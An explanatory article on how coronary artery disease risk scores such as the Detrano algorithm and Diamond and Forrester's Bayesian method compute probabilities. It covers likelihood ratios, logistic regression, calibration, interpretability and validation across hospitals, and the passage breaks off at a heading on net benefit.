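# Interpretable Machine Learning in the Diagnosis of Coronary Artery Disease: The Detrano Algorithm and Clinical Risk Scores

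## What a coronary risk score does

A coronary risk score combines a few facts about a patient, such as age, sex and the type of chest pain, into a probability of coronary artery disease (CAD), a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart muscle. Doctors use the probability to decide who needs further tests. Cardiologists have built such scores since the 1970s. In 1989 Robert Detrano and colleagues published one, now known as the Detrano algorithm, based on the records of 303 patients at the Cleveland Clinic. Those records later became a standard dataset for teaching machine learning, in which programs derive rules from examples, and for teaching methods that explain what such programs compute.

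### The disease and the pain

CAD develops as fatty deposits build up in the artery wall. A narrowed artery may carry enough blood at rest but too little when the person climbs stairs. The heart muscle then runs short of oxygen, which often causes pain called angina. People mostly feel it in the chest, but Hirsch, Baur and colleagues (2026) also mention the jaw, neck, arms and upper back in *2024 European Society of Cardiology guidelines*, a Dutch commentary on the current European advice.

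In invasive coronary angiography, a cardiologist threads a thin tube through an artery in the wrist or groin up to the heart, injects dye and films the vessels with X-rays to see any narrowing directly. Most studies of risk scores treat the result as the correct diagnosis. The procedure occasionally causes serious harm, so doctors avoid performing it on everyone with chest pain.

Researchers usually count CAD as "obstructive" when at least one major vessel has lost 50% of its diameter. Because area varies with the square of the diameter, such a vessel has lost three quarters of its cross-section. The threshold is a convention, and a 55% narrowing may still let enough blood through, so cardiologists often measure the pressure on either side of a moderate narrowing before they decide to treat it. Angina can also come from spasm, or from disease in vessels too small for angiography to show.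 A score built on angiograms therefore estimates the chance of a narrowing, which differs somewhat from the chance that the heart is causing the pain.

Three features of the pain matter most: the patient feels it behind the breastbone, exertion brings it on, and rest or the drug nitroglycerin relieves it within about ten minutes. Pain with all three is typical angina, pain with two is atypical angina, and pain with only one is non-anginal. *Application of Conditional Probability Analysis to the Clinical Diagnosis* (Diamond, Forrester and colleagues, 1980) used the fourth category for people with no pain, whereas *Obstructive Coronary Artery Disease Improved Prediction by the COME-CCT Pretest Probability Calculator* (Wieske, Walther and colleagues, 2025) used it for people whose chest pain has none of the three features.

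The chest pain categories separate patients strongly. In the table that Diamond and colleagues used, men in their fifties had a 92% chance of CAD with typical angina, 59% with atypical angina, 22% with non-anginal pain and 10% with no pain. These figures are far too high for patients today. But most people with CAD do not report typical angina. *Coronary computed tomographic angiography as gatekeeper for new-onset stable angina* (2021) puts the share who do at 10–15%. Wieske and colleagues found a share of 47% among patients with obstructive CAD, but all of these patients had already been referred for angiography, and doctors' choices about whom to refer probably explain much of the difference.

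### One patient, and the decision

*Great debate* (Andreotti, Thiele and colleagues, 2026) describes a 53-year-old man with constricting chest pain that comes on with exertion and does not go away promptly when he rests. He smokes and has high blood pressure and diabetes, and his father had a heart attack at 49. The score that the European Society of Cardiology has recommended since 2024, the risk factor-weighted clinical likelihood (RF-CL) model, uses his age, sex, symptoms and number of risk factors to estimate a 17% probability of obstructive CAD. This is his pre-test probability, the chance of disease before the next test.

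Under the European guideline, his doctor can order either CT angiography or functional imaging at 17%. Patients at 5% or below can usually go without further testing. For those between 5% and 15%, a quick scan for calcium in the arteries may first show whether they need more testing. CT angiography, a scan that shows the coronary arteries after an injection of dye into a vein, is an option between 5% and 50%. Functional imaging, which looks for heart muscle that lacks blood or moves badly under stress, is an option between 15% and 85%. The guideline recommends going straight to invasive angiography on probability alone only above 85%.

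At 17%, this man qualifies for either kind of non-invasive test. His exercise electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity during effort, showed a dip in one part of the trace that can indicate a lack of blood to the heart. CT angiography then found a 50–69% narrowing in one artery. An ultrasound scan of his heart under drug-induced stress showed weak movement in two of 16 segments.

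Each result should change the 17% estimate. The European Society of Cardiology recommends adjusting the estimate for an abnormal exercise ECG but gives no weights, which both Andreotti and colleagues and Hirsch and colleagues criticise. The RF-CL model alone never gives an estimate above 45%, so the guideline leaves it unclear how a patient reaches the 85% that justifies invasive angiography. Probability theory provides a way to make the adjustment.

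### How a test result changes a probability

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it detects, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Wieske and colleagues pooled 5,332 patients who had both CT and invasive angiography. CT detected obstructive disease in 2,251 of the 2,573 patients who had it, a sensitivity of 87.5%, and correctly cleared 2,031 of the 2,759 who did not, a specificity of 73.6%.

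The likelihood ratio combines the two. It measures how much more often a given result turns up in people with the disease than in people without it:

Positive result: LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.875 / 0.264 ≈ 3.3

Negative result: LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.125 / 0.736 ≈ 0.17

Bayes' theorem then gives the post-test probability, the chance of disease once the result is in. Write D for disease and T for the test result:

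P(D given T) = P(D) × P(T given D) / [P(D) × P(T given D) + P(no D) × P(T given no D)]

The arithmetic is easier in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. In that form the theorem reads:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The 53-year-old's odds of obstructive disease before the scan are 0.17 / 0.83, or about 0.2. A positive CT scan multiplies them by 3.3 to give 0.68, a probability of 40%, so on these figures he is still more likely than not to be free of the disease. A negative scan would have lowered the probability to about 3%, low enough to stop testing. The figures are rough for him because they come from patients who were already due to have angiography, and a test can perform differently in people with milder symptoms.

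A patient's probability of coronary artery disease after a test depends as much on the probability beforehand as on the test result. In Wieske and colleagues' model, a 55-year-old man with typical angina who had been referred for angiography had a 66% probability of disease before a scan. A positive scan raised it to 86%, and a negative scan lowered it only to 28%.

The exercise ECG is much weaker. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Exercise Stress Testing, Stress Echocardiography, Myocardial Scintigraphy* (2025) gives it a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 62%. Its positive likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5, so a positive result raises the man's probability of disease only from 17% to 24%. Diamond and colleagues combined tests by using the post-test probability of one as the pre-test probability of the next. Combining the ECG and the CT scan this way brings his probability to about 51%.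 This method is valid only if the tests' errors are independent. If the same feature of a patient's heart causes both tests to err, the second result should change the probability less than the formula does.

Calling a test simply "positive" also throws information away. In the published data that Diamond and colleagues pooled, a dip of 0.10 to 0.15 millivolts on the exercise ECG appeared in 23% of patients with CAD and 11% of those without, a ratio of about 2. A dip of 0.25 millivolts or more appeared in 19.5% and 0.5%, a ratio of 39. (The 0.5% has a standard error as large as itself, so 39 could easily be off by a lot.)

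The same quantities explain why guidelines set thresholds for testing. In 2013 the European Society of Cardiology advised testing only patients whose probability of disease was between 15% and 85%, and *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning. Non-invasive tests had a sensitivity and specificity of about 85%, so they were wrong about 15 times in 100. Among 100 patients with a 10% probability of disease, declaring them all healthy would produce about ten mistakes, and testing them all would produce about fifteen. This argument assumes that a missed case is no worse than a false alarm, which few patients would accept, and it leaves out the cost and harm of the test.

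### Logistic regression

Bayes' theorem handles results one at a time. Logistic regression handles many facts about a patient at once, and it is the method behind the Detrano algorithm. It gives each fact a weight, adds up the weighted facts and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are the patient's characteristics, or predictors, the b's are the weights, and z is the natural logarithm of the odds. A computer finds the weights that make the observed outcomes in a set of past patients most probable.

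Suppose, with invented weights, that z = −6.45 + 0.05 × age + 1.0 if the patient is a man + 0.6 × the number of typical pain features. For a man of 53 with two features, z = −6.45 + 2.65 + 1.0 + 1.2 = −1.6, and p is about 17%. If his pain also went away promptly with rest, z would rise by 0.6, which would multiply his odds by e^0.6, or about 1.8, and raise p to about 27%. A weight in logistic regression thus acts like the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, but the computer fits all the weights together, so two predictors that carry the same information need not count twice.

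### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

A risk score can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients with the disease above patients without it. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC, also called the c-statistic), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the disease occurs. If a score is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% probability have the disease.

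Imagine forty patients whom a score sorts into four groups of ten.

| Predicted probability | Cases expected in ten | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1 |
| 40% | 4 | 2 |
| 60% | 6 | 3 |
| 80% | 8 | 4 |

The score ranks the groups perfectly, but every predicted probability is twice the true one. Under the European thresholds, patients in the lowest group would qualify for functional imaging because their predicted probability is 20%, although their true probability is 10%. Halving every prediction would fully correct the calibration without changing the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order.

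That AUC is only 0.67, and no reordering of the four groups could improve it, since each group mixes sick and healthy people. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (van Dalen, 2026) reports the same figure from a simulation of 100,000 people whose outcomes were generated to match their assigned risks exactly. Even a score that gave each person's exact risk had an AUC of 0.67 when the risks followed a bell curve. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the risks clustered near 0 and 100%. Van Dalen concludes that calibration should decide whether a risk score is fit for use. That seems right for a score used with a decision threshold, but calibration alone is not enough. A score that gave all forty patients a 25% risk would predict the total correctly but would not help anyone choose whom to test. The RF-CL model has an AUC of about 0.75.

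*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether something will happen later. The Detrano algorithm and the RF-CL model are diagnostic, whereas the Framingham score is prognostic because it estimates a person's risk of coronary disease over the next ten years. Researchers can check a diagnostic score against an angiogram within weeks, but checking a prognostic score takes years of follow-up, during which treatment may prevent the events it predicts.

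*Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) compared two American ten-year risk scores in 6,098 adults. The AUCs were nearly identical, 0.730 for the older equations and 0.727 for the newer ones, PREVENT. But the number of heart attacks and strokes that occurred was only 50–64% of what the older equations predicted, depending on the risk category, against 81–115% for PREVENT. Doctors use the predicted risks to decide who should take a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, so this difference matters to patients, and comparing only the AUCs would miss it.

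### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. Logistic regression is an example, because a doctor who has the model's weights can work through it by hand. A short decision tree is another. Basile, Villaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, contrast such methods with "black-box" models, whose calculations are too large or complicated for anyone to follow. Researchers use post hoc explanations for these, applying a second method to the finished model to explain its output. SHAP, for example, assigns each input a share of a single prediction. Many writers treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms.

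A post hoc explanation is flawed because it only approximates the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) reply that human experts also give reasons that do not reproduce how they reached a judgement, and that people sensibly rely on them anyway. How well this reply works depends on what the doctor wants the explanation for.

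A doctor with the formula can check a score by redoing the sum, and can find a mistake such as a wrongly entered age. An approximate explanation may miss the mistake, so Rudin's objection to such explanations is strongest here. In the review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025), eleven studies found that clinicians wanted to know which features a model used and how much each one counted.

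Knowing how a score is calculated also helps a doctor contest the result. The RF-CL model counts risk factors, so a newly diagnosed, mild case of diabetes adds as much as twenty years of badly controlled disease. A doctor who knows this has a specific reason to think 17% is too low for a patient with long-standing, badly controlled diabetes. With only the number, the doctor could disagree but couldn't check whether the disagreement was justified. Some clinicians also hope to learn from a model which findings deserve attention. They can, but care is needed because a weight describes a pattern in past patients, and changing the finding may not change the disease.

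The patient also needs to know what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes the options. Before any test, the doctor could tell the 53-year-old that about 17 in a hundred men like him have an artery narrowed by half or more, and that after a clear CT scan the figure would be about three.

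## Deriving a probability of disease: Bayes' theorem and the Detrano algorithm

Researchers have built scores for CAD in two main ways. The first uses Bayes' theorem to combine figures from medical journals on how common CAD is among people of a given age, sex and type of chest pain, and on how often each test is wrong. The second uses logistic regression to find the weights that best fit the angiogram results of patients at one hospital. George Diamond and James Forrester, cardiologists at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, published the best-known version of the first method in 1979. Robert Detrano's group at the Cleveland Clinic tried that method and then turned to the second.

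### Diamond and Forrester's method

In *Analysis of probability as an aid in the clinical diagnosis* (1979), Diamond and Forrester reviewed the medical literature for two sets of numbers. The first was a table of pre-test probabilities. They pooled 28,948 patients and sorted them by age, sex and type of chest pain into 32 groups. Diamond and colleagues reprinted the table a year later. Rounded, it reads:

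| Patient | Typical angina | Atypical angina | Non-anginal pain | No pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 30–39 | 70% | 22% | 5% | 2% |
| Man, 40–49 | 87% | 46% | 14% | 6% |
| Man, 50–59 | 92% | 59% | 22% | 10% |
| Man, 60–69 | 94% | 67% | 28% | 12% |
| Woman, 30–39 | 26% | 4% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Woman, 40–49 | 55% | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| Woman, 50–59 | 79% | 32% | 8% | 3% |
| Woman, 60–69 | 91% | 54% | 19% | 8% |

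Some cells are much less certain than others. Among patients with typical angina, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for women under 50 and 1 point or less for men over 40. These figures measure only sampling error. The paper acknowledges that each estimate probably contains some unknown bias, but suggests that pooling many investigators' results kept it small. Pooling reduces bias when hospitals err in different directions, but it cannot remove a bias they share, such as a habit of sending mainly the patients most likely to have the disease for angiography, and later studies found the table's probabilities too high.

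For the second set of numbers, Diamond and Forrester pooled data on 6,599 patients who had undergone angiography and at least one of four tests, and recorded how often each test result occurred in people with and without CAD. The tests included the exercise ECG; cardiac fluoroscopy, a live X-ray that shows calcium in the artery walls; and cardiokymography, which records how the chest wall moves over the beating heart.

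The fourth was the thallium scan. Staff inject a slightly radioactive tracer during exercise, and the heart muscle absorbs it in proportion to its blood supply. Poorly supplied muscle appears as a gap in the camera image. If the gap fills in over the next few hours, the muscle is alive but short of blood during exercise. A gap that remains is usually a scar. In the pooled studies, 71% of patients with CAD and 6% of those without it had a gap that filled in, a likelihood ratio of about 12. A gap that remained was only 1.4 times as common in patients with CAD as in those without it.

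A doctor looks up the patient's pre-test probability, converts it to odds, and multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each test result in turn.

A 55-year-old woman with atypical angina has a pre-test probability of 32%, or odds of 0.48. A reversible thallium defect multiplies the odds by 11.6, which raises her probability to 85%. If her exercise ECG is then normal (likelihood ratio 0.23), her probability falls to 56%. Fluoroscopy that shows no calcium (likelihood ratio 0.44) lowers it to 36%, close to where she started. The order of the tests does not matter, because the likelihood ratios are multiplied together.

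The method fails for calcium in all three coronary arteries, which appeared in 14.5% of the patients with CAD and in none of the others. The likelihood ratio is therefore infinite, and Bayes' theorem gives every patient with this result a 100% probability of CAD, including a 35-year-old woman without symptoms whose initial probability was 0.3%. The standard error does not reveal the problem, because its formula also gives zero when the observed frequency is zero. Statisticians often avoid this by adding half a patient to each count before dividing.

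### How well it worked

Diamond and colleagues tried the procedure on 43 patients who had all four tests and then an angiogram. In 30 of them, at least one test disagreed with the angiogram. The combined probabilities matched the angiograms much better. In the 12 patients without CAD, the average probability of CAD fell from 25% before the tests to 7% afterwards, and in the 31 with CAD it rose from 56% to 94%.

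They also used the probabilities to decide when to stop testing. After the exercise ECG and fluoroscopy, 26 of the 43 patients had a probability of disease below 10% or above 90%, and all 26 were classified correctly. Giving the other two tests only to the remaining 17 would have moved eight more past these thresholds. The usual pairing of exercise ECG and thallium scan gave agreeing results in only 27 patients. On these figures, testing in stages would have settled 34 patients for 16% less money. The authors thought 43 patients too few to recommend any particular set of tests, which seems right.

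The study's evidence that its probabilities matched the real frequency of disease is weaker than it looks. Four tests allow 15 combinations, so 43 patients produced 645 estimates. Of the 133 estimates below 10%, 20 (15%) belonged to patients who had CAD. The reported figure was 6.4%, adjusted because the study had far more patients with CAD than without. That adjusted figure describes a hypothetical group in which half the patients have CAD, so 15% is fairer for these patients. The 15% is still rough, since a handful of patients may account for all 20 estimates.

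Diamond's group then turned the method into CADENZA, a program for early personal computers. Diamond, Staniloff and colleagues (1983), in *Computer-assisted diagnosis in the noninvasive evaluation of patients*, applied it to 1,097 patients without a previous heart attack. The program combined symptoms and the four tests with risk factors weighted according to the Framingham study and a scan of the heart's pumping that uses radioactively labelled blood. Only 170 of these patients had an angiogram. For 969 patients, the researchers counted heart attacks and similar events over the following year, which is a different outcome from a narrowed artery because a patient with a 60% narrowing may easily go a year without any event.

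A 1982 study compared such calculations with the judgment of 91 cardiologists. Each cardiologist read written summaries of eight patients, including full exercise test results, and estimated the probability of CAD. The researchers scored each estimate against the angiogram on a scale from 0 to 100. The cardiologists averaged 80.2. A published table that used only age, sex, symptoms and the dip in the exercise ECG averaged 78.0, and a computer program that also used risk factors, the resting ECG and several exercise measurements averaged 83.1. The gaps were small, but the researchers judged both to be larger than chance would explain. The program's advantage over the table probably came from its additional inputs, since both methods relied on Bayes' theorem.

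Averaging several doctors' estimates also helps. When Diamond and colleagues asked five cardiologists about the same 30 cases, a single cardiologist's estimate typically differed from the calculated probability by about 17 points, while the average of the five differed by about 5. Individual doctors disagreed most about patients whose calculated probability was between 30% and 70%, where advice would be most useful.

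### When two tests miss the same patients

This method assumes that, among people with CAD and among people without it, one test result gives no information about another. Diamond and colleagues argued that their four tests met this condition because they measure different things: electrical activity, calcium deposits, movement and blood flow. But the tests share one source of error, mild disease. A single moderate narrowing may leave enough blood flow for both the ECG and the thallium scan to look normal.

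The Cleveland patients on whom Detrano built his algorithm show how much this matters. In that group, a dip of at least 0.1 millivolts in the exercise ECG had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 73%. The thallium scan had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 79%. For a patient who starts at 50%, with odds of 1, the calculation for two positive results is:

After a positive ECG: 1 × 0.66 / 0.27 = 2.4, a probability of 71%

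After a positive thallium scan as well: 2.4 × 0.73 / 0.21 = 8.5, a probability of 89.5%

The patient records show how often the two results occurred together, so they allow a direct check of the independence assumption. The copy prepared by Gennari (1990) includes both results for 138 patients with CAD and 163 without. Both tests were positive in 73 of the 138 and in 11 of the 163. The likelihood ratio of two positive results is therefore (73/138) / (11/163), or 7.8, and the patient's probability is 88.7%. Assuming independence overstated the probability by less than one percentage point.

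When both tests are normal, the independence calculation lowers the probability of CAD from 50% to 14%. In the records, both tests were normal in 19 of the 138 patients with CAD and 95 of the 163 without, which gives 19% from the same starting point. The 2013 European guideline advised against testing patients with a probability below 15%, so the two figures would lead to different decisions.

The error comes from the patients with CAD. Both tests missed 19 of these 138 patients, when about 13 would be expected if the tests erred independently. Among patients without CAD, the two tests agreed about as often as chance predicts. *Critical analysis of the application of Bayes' theorem to sequential testing* (1984) found the same pattern in 147 other patients. Each test's sensitivity depended partly on the other test's result, but its specificity did not. The exercise ECG also detected CAD more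 often when several vessels had narrowed than when only one had, as the mild-disease explanation would predict. The paper still found the calculated probabilities remarkably close to the observed ones, and suggests the method is most useful for patients whose initial probability of CAD is near 50% and whose two tests agree.

Detrano's group reported a more reassuring result the same year in *Bayesian probability analysis*. They gave 154 patients an exercise ECG, a thallium scan and fluoroscopy before angiography, and found every pair of tests independent, both in patients with CAD and in those without. But only 68 of the patients had CAD, and a dependence as strong as the one in the later Cleveland records could easily go unnoticed in a group that small. Three tests can also be independent in pairs but not all together, although there is no particular reason to expect that here.

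The group then checked whether the tests moved patients in the correct direction between low, intermediate and high probability of CAD. Of the 68 patients with CAD, 17 moved up at least one level and seven moved down. Of the 76 without it, 34 moved down and 10 moved up. These groups total 144 patients, ten fewer than were enrolled. Correct moves outnumbered wrong ones by three to one, which is good evidence that the method predicts CAD better than age, sex and chest pain alone. It is weaker evidence that a patient given an 80% probability has an 80% chance of CAD.

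Dependence becomes more serious as the number of tests grows, because each additional test can repeat information that the calculation has already used. In the extreme case, entering the same result twice would square its likelihood ratio. A program like CADENZA, with seven kinds of input, is more likely to count the same information twice than a calculation with two.

### From published rates to fitted weights

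Logistic regression does not need this assumption, because it fits all the weights together. However, those weights depend on the patients used to fit them, who might come from only one hospital, whereas CADENZA's figures came from dozens.

Greenberg, Ellestad and Clover (1984) compared CADENZA with a formula weighted on their own patients, using 113 people who had both an exercise ECG and an angiogram. The two methods had similar overall accuracy. The formula detected 75% of patients with one narrowed vessel and CADENZA only 33%, but CADENZA judged the severity of disease better. The formula had the advantage of being tested where it was developed, so the results do not show how either method would perform elsewhere.

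In 1986 Detrano's group compared four ways of calculating the probability of CAD, some based on Bayes' theorem and others on discriminant functions. A discriminant function is a formula that separates patients with a disease from patients without it, here logistic regression. All four ranked the patients about equally well, but they differed in how closely their probabilities matched the observed frequency of CAD.

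Double counting evidence can produce such a result. Suppose one method gives two patients probabilities of 60% and 80%, which are odds of 1.5 and 4. A method that used all the evidence twice would square the odds, giving probabilities of 69% and 94%. Both methods have the same AUC because they rank the patients in the same order. But a doctor who sends everyone above 85% straight to angiography would send the second patient only when using the second method.

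### The 303 patients and the 352 formulas

*International application of a new probability algorithm* (Detrano, Janosi and colleagues, 1989) describes the algorithm that came out of this work. Its data came from 303 consecutive patients who had angiography at the Cleveland Clinic between 1981 and 1984. The researchers took these patients as they arrived, but the patients' own doctors had already selected them by referring them for angiography, and 139 (46%) had CAD. Of these, 55 had one narrowed vessel, 36 had two, 35 had three, and 13 had a narrowing in the left main artery, which supplies most of the heart.

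The staff who read the other tests did not know what the angiogram showed. This matters because many readings are judgement calls. A reader who knows that an artery is blocked may call a faint gap on the thallium scan abnormal, which makes the scan look more accurate than it is.

The researchers recorded 13 variables for each patient:

- age, sex and type of chest pain
- resting blood pressure, cholesterol and whether fasting blood sugar was above 120 milligrams per decilitre
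- the resting ECG
- from the exercise test, the highest heart rate, whether exercise brought on angina, the depth of the dip in the ECG, and the slope of the trace at that point
- the number of major vessels with visible calcium on fluoroscopy
- the thallium scan result

Few doctors could have used a single regression on all 13 variables, the simplest option, because many hospitals in the 1980s did not perform every test on every patient. The formula adds up 13 weighted terms, and one of them is missing for a patient who has never had a thallium scan. Leaving out that term has the same effect as entering a zero, which may stand for a normal result or for a value no patient can have, depending on how the researchers coded the test. Filling in the average value is safer, but the weights are still the ones meant for patients whose real result is known.

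The right weight for one variable depends on which others the doctor knows. Typical angina and a dip in the exercise ECG often occur together, so they give some of the same information, and each should count for less when the doctor knows both than when the doctor knows only one. Detrano and colleagues therefore fitted a separate logistic regression for each set of variables that a doctor might have.

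Thirteen variables can form 2¹³ − 1 = 8,191 sets of one or more. The researchers kept 352 that they considered "clinically relevant". Many of the rest make little sense in practice, since no doctor has a patient's thallium scan without knowing the patient's age. For a new patient, the computer calculates the probability with the formula that matches the available results. To check the calculation by hand, the doctor needs to know which of the 352 formulas the computer used.

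The design handles missing results well as long as doctors omit tests for reasons unrelated to the disease. Only six of the 303 Cleveland patients lacked a value, so the formula for patients without a thallium scan was derived from patients who had one, with the result ignored. If doctors elsewhere skip the scan mainly when the diagnosis already seems obvious, the patients without a scan will be sicker than that formula assumes. Adding a test also switches the patient to a formula with slightly different weights for every variable, so part of the change in probability may be unrelated to the new result.

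### Working a formula by hand

The 1986 study included a formula with only three variables, and it is simple enough to work through in full. Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, gives its coefficients, with z again the logarithm of the odds:

z = −2.29 + 0.07 × age − 0.85 × sex − 1.10 × pain

The pain codes run from 1 for typical angina to 4 for no pain. To check the coefficients, Pattabhi fitted the same model to the public copy of the Cleveland records, which Janosi, Steinbrunn and colleagues (1989) released as *Heart Disease*. All four numbers matched to two decimals after Pattabhi reversed the pain codes, which the documentation lists in the wrong order.

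Using the formula requires knowing how sex is coded, and the coefficients help to identify the coding. A fitted logistic regression reproduces the overall share of disease in its own patients, so the formula should give an average Cleveland patient a probability near 46%. The average age was about 54, just over two thirds of patients were men, and the average pain score was 1.84. The formula gives this average patient 45% if men are coded −1 and women +1, and 31% if men are coded 0 and women 1. Rounding in the coefficients could shift either figure by about seven points, which is too little to bring 31% up to 46%, so the first coding fits.

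For a man of 55 with typical angina:

z = −2.29 + 3.85 + 0.85 − 1.10 = 1.31, so p = 79%

For a woman of the same age with the same pain:

z = −2.29 + 3.85 − 0.85 − 1.10 = −0.39, so p = 40%

The weights translate into odds. Ten more years of age double the odds of CAD (e^0.7 ≈ 2.0). Being a man multiplies them by about 5.5 compared with a woman (e^1.7). Each step down the pain scale divides them by three. The formula gives the following probabilities at 55, next to Diamond and Forrester's figures for patients in their fifties:

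| Patient and pain | Cleveland formula, 1986 | Diamond and Forrester, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Man, typical angina | 79% | 92% |
| Man, atypical angina | 55% | 59% |
| Man, non-anginal pain | 29% | 22% |
| Man, no pain | 12% | 10% |
| Woman, typical angina | 40% | 79% |
| Woman, atypical angina | 18% | 32% |
| Woman, non-anginal pain | 7% | 8% |
| Woman, no pain | 2% | 3% |

The two methods roughly agree for men but disagree sharply for women with typical angina. In the Cleveland records, a little over half of the women with typical angina had CAD, so one method's estimate is too high and the other's is too low. Nearly four fifths of the men with typical angina had CAD, which matches the formula's estimate.

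The formula's single weight for pain causes some of the trouble, because it gives every step on the pain scale the same effect. Pattabhi's corrected figures for Cleveland are 73% with CAD among patients with typical angina, 21% with atypical angina, 18% with non-anginal pain and 30% with no pain. The first step down the scale divides the odds of CAD by about ten, the second barely changes them, and the third doubles them. The rise at the end probably reflects referral, since doctors seldom send a person without pain for angiography unless something else has worried them. The group without pain also had only 23 patients, seven of whom had CAD, so the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

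The 53-year-old man with a 17% probability under the modern score has a 52% probability under the Cleveland formula and 59% under Diamond and Forrester's table. He had two of the three features of typical angina, so his pain score in the Cleveland formula is 2. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the formula describes men whom Cleveland doctors in the early 1980s had already judged to need an angiogram.

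A published formula can give wrong probabilities when its variables are coded differently in new data, even if every coefficient is right. Pattabhi's refit of a seven-variable formula reproduced the weights almost exactly but gave a constant of −1.29, where the 1986 paper has −2.33. The difference of 1.04 equals the weight for each calcified vessel. The original researchers apparently coded the number of vessels as 1 to 4, whereas the public file codes it as 0 to 3. Putting the public file's values into the published formula would therefore divide every patient's odds of disease by 2.8, so a patient with a true probability of 50% would be given 26%.

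### Whether 303 patients were enough

A regression is more likely to fit chance patterns in its data when it has more weights or fewer patients in the smaller of the two groups, here the 139 patients with CAD. An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten patients in that group per weight. With one weight for each of its 13 variables, the Cleveland regression narrowly met this minimum, at 10.7.

The full formula passes only because it treats categories as numbers. Chest pain, the resting ECG, the ECG slope and the thallium scan each have three or four categories. A separate weight for every category would bring the total to 18, leaving fewer than eight diseased patients per weight. Scoring chest pain from 1 to 4 saves two weights but assumes equal steps between categories, which the records contradict. With so few patients, the researchers had to accept one problem or the other. The smaller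 formulas are safer in this respect, and the one with three variables had 46 diseased patients per weight.

A more modern approach starts with a modest demand, that the study should at least pin down the overall share of patients with the disease. To estimate a share p to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a study needs

n = (1.96 / 0.05)² × p × (1 − p) = 1,537 × 0.46 × 0.54 ≈ 382 patients

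The Cleveland dataset had 303 patients, which puts the margin of error at about 5.6 percentage points. The shortfall is small, but this calculation is for a model with no variables, which gives every patient the same 46% probability of disease. Estimating reliable weights for 13 variables usually takes more patients, though the number depends on how strongly the variables predict the disease.

In Cleveland the variables predicted disease strongly, which partly makes up for the small number of patients. Pattabhi fitted a logistic regression to four fifths of the Cleveland patients, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every patient had been tested. The AUC was 0.90, and 0.91 with a separate weight for each type of pain. A formula fitted mostly to chance patterns would have done much worse on patients left out of the fitting. So 303 patients were enough to fit a formula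 that ranks others from the same hospital, at least when it uses most of the variables.

The 139 patients with CAD were too few to fit separate formulas for smaller groups. Only about 25 of them were women, so a formula for women alone would have had about two diseased patients for each of the remaining 12 variables. The three-variable formula gives women the same weights for age and pain as men, and those weights mainly describe men because most of the patients were men.

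The constant in each formula reflects the Cleveland patients, nearly half of whom had CAD. More patients from Cleveland would have made the weights more precise, but they would have come through the same referrals. Detrano and colleagues wanted to know how the algorithm would perform in hospitals where the share of patients with CAD was different, so they tested it in Budapest, Long Beach and Switzerland, where the share ranged from 38% to 84%.

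## Testing the algorithm in other hospitals

External validation means testing an unchanged model on patients from a different place or time than those used to build it. Detrano and colleagues did this with 768 patients in three countries, all of whom had angiography. They also ran CADENZA, the program based on Bayes' theorem, on the same patients.

To check the probabilities, the researchers sorted each hospital's patients by predicted probability, divided them into fifths, and compared the average prediction in each fifth with the share who had CAD. The overestimation index is the average of the five gaps. Since the fifths are the same size, it equals the average prediction minus the share of patients with CAD, in percentage points.

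| Hospitals | Patients | With CAD | Detrano algorithm | CADENZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest | 425 | 38% | +10 | +16 |
| Long Beach | 200 | 75% | +5 | +11 |
| Zurich and Basel | 143 | 81% | −7 | +2 |

The paper's abstract gives 84% for the Swiss group, but its discussion gives 81% and its table supports 81%.

In Budapest the Detrano algorithm gave patients an average disease probability of 48% and CADENZA gave 54%, but only 38% had the disease. The difference between the two methods in Budapest and Long Beach was far larger than chance would produce. In Switzerland CADENZA's average was closer to the actual rate. However, an average can be accurate even when the predictions behind it are not. If predictions were 20 points too high in the top fifth and 20 points too low in the bottom fifth, the errors would cancel out.

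### Correct classifications

The researchers also measured the share of patients each method classified correctly at thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, calling everyone above the threshold diseased and everyone else healthy. The documentation of the public data files repeats the shares for 0.5. The last column here adds the share for the better of two rules that need no tests: calling every patient healthy or calling every patient diseased.

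| Hospitals | Detrano algorithm | CADENZA | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest | 77% | 74% | 62% (all healthy) |
| Long Beach | 79% | 77% | 75% (all diseased) |
| Zurich and Basel | 81% | 81% | 81% (all diseased) |

The algorithm is most accurate in Switzerland and least accurate in Budapest. However, compared with giving every patient the hospital's more common diagnosis, it improves accuracy by 15 percentage points in Budapest and not at all in Switzerland. In Long Beach, it classified about eight more of the 200 patients correctly than the rule "everyone has CAD", a difference that could well be due to chance.

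### Net benefit

Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Net benefit lets the decision threshold set their relative weight:

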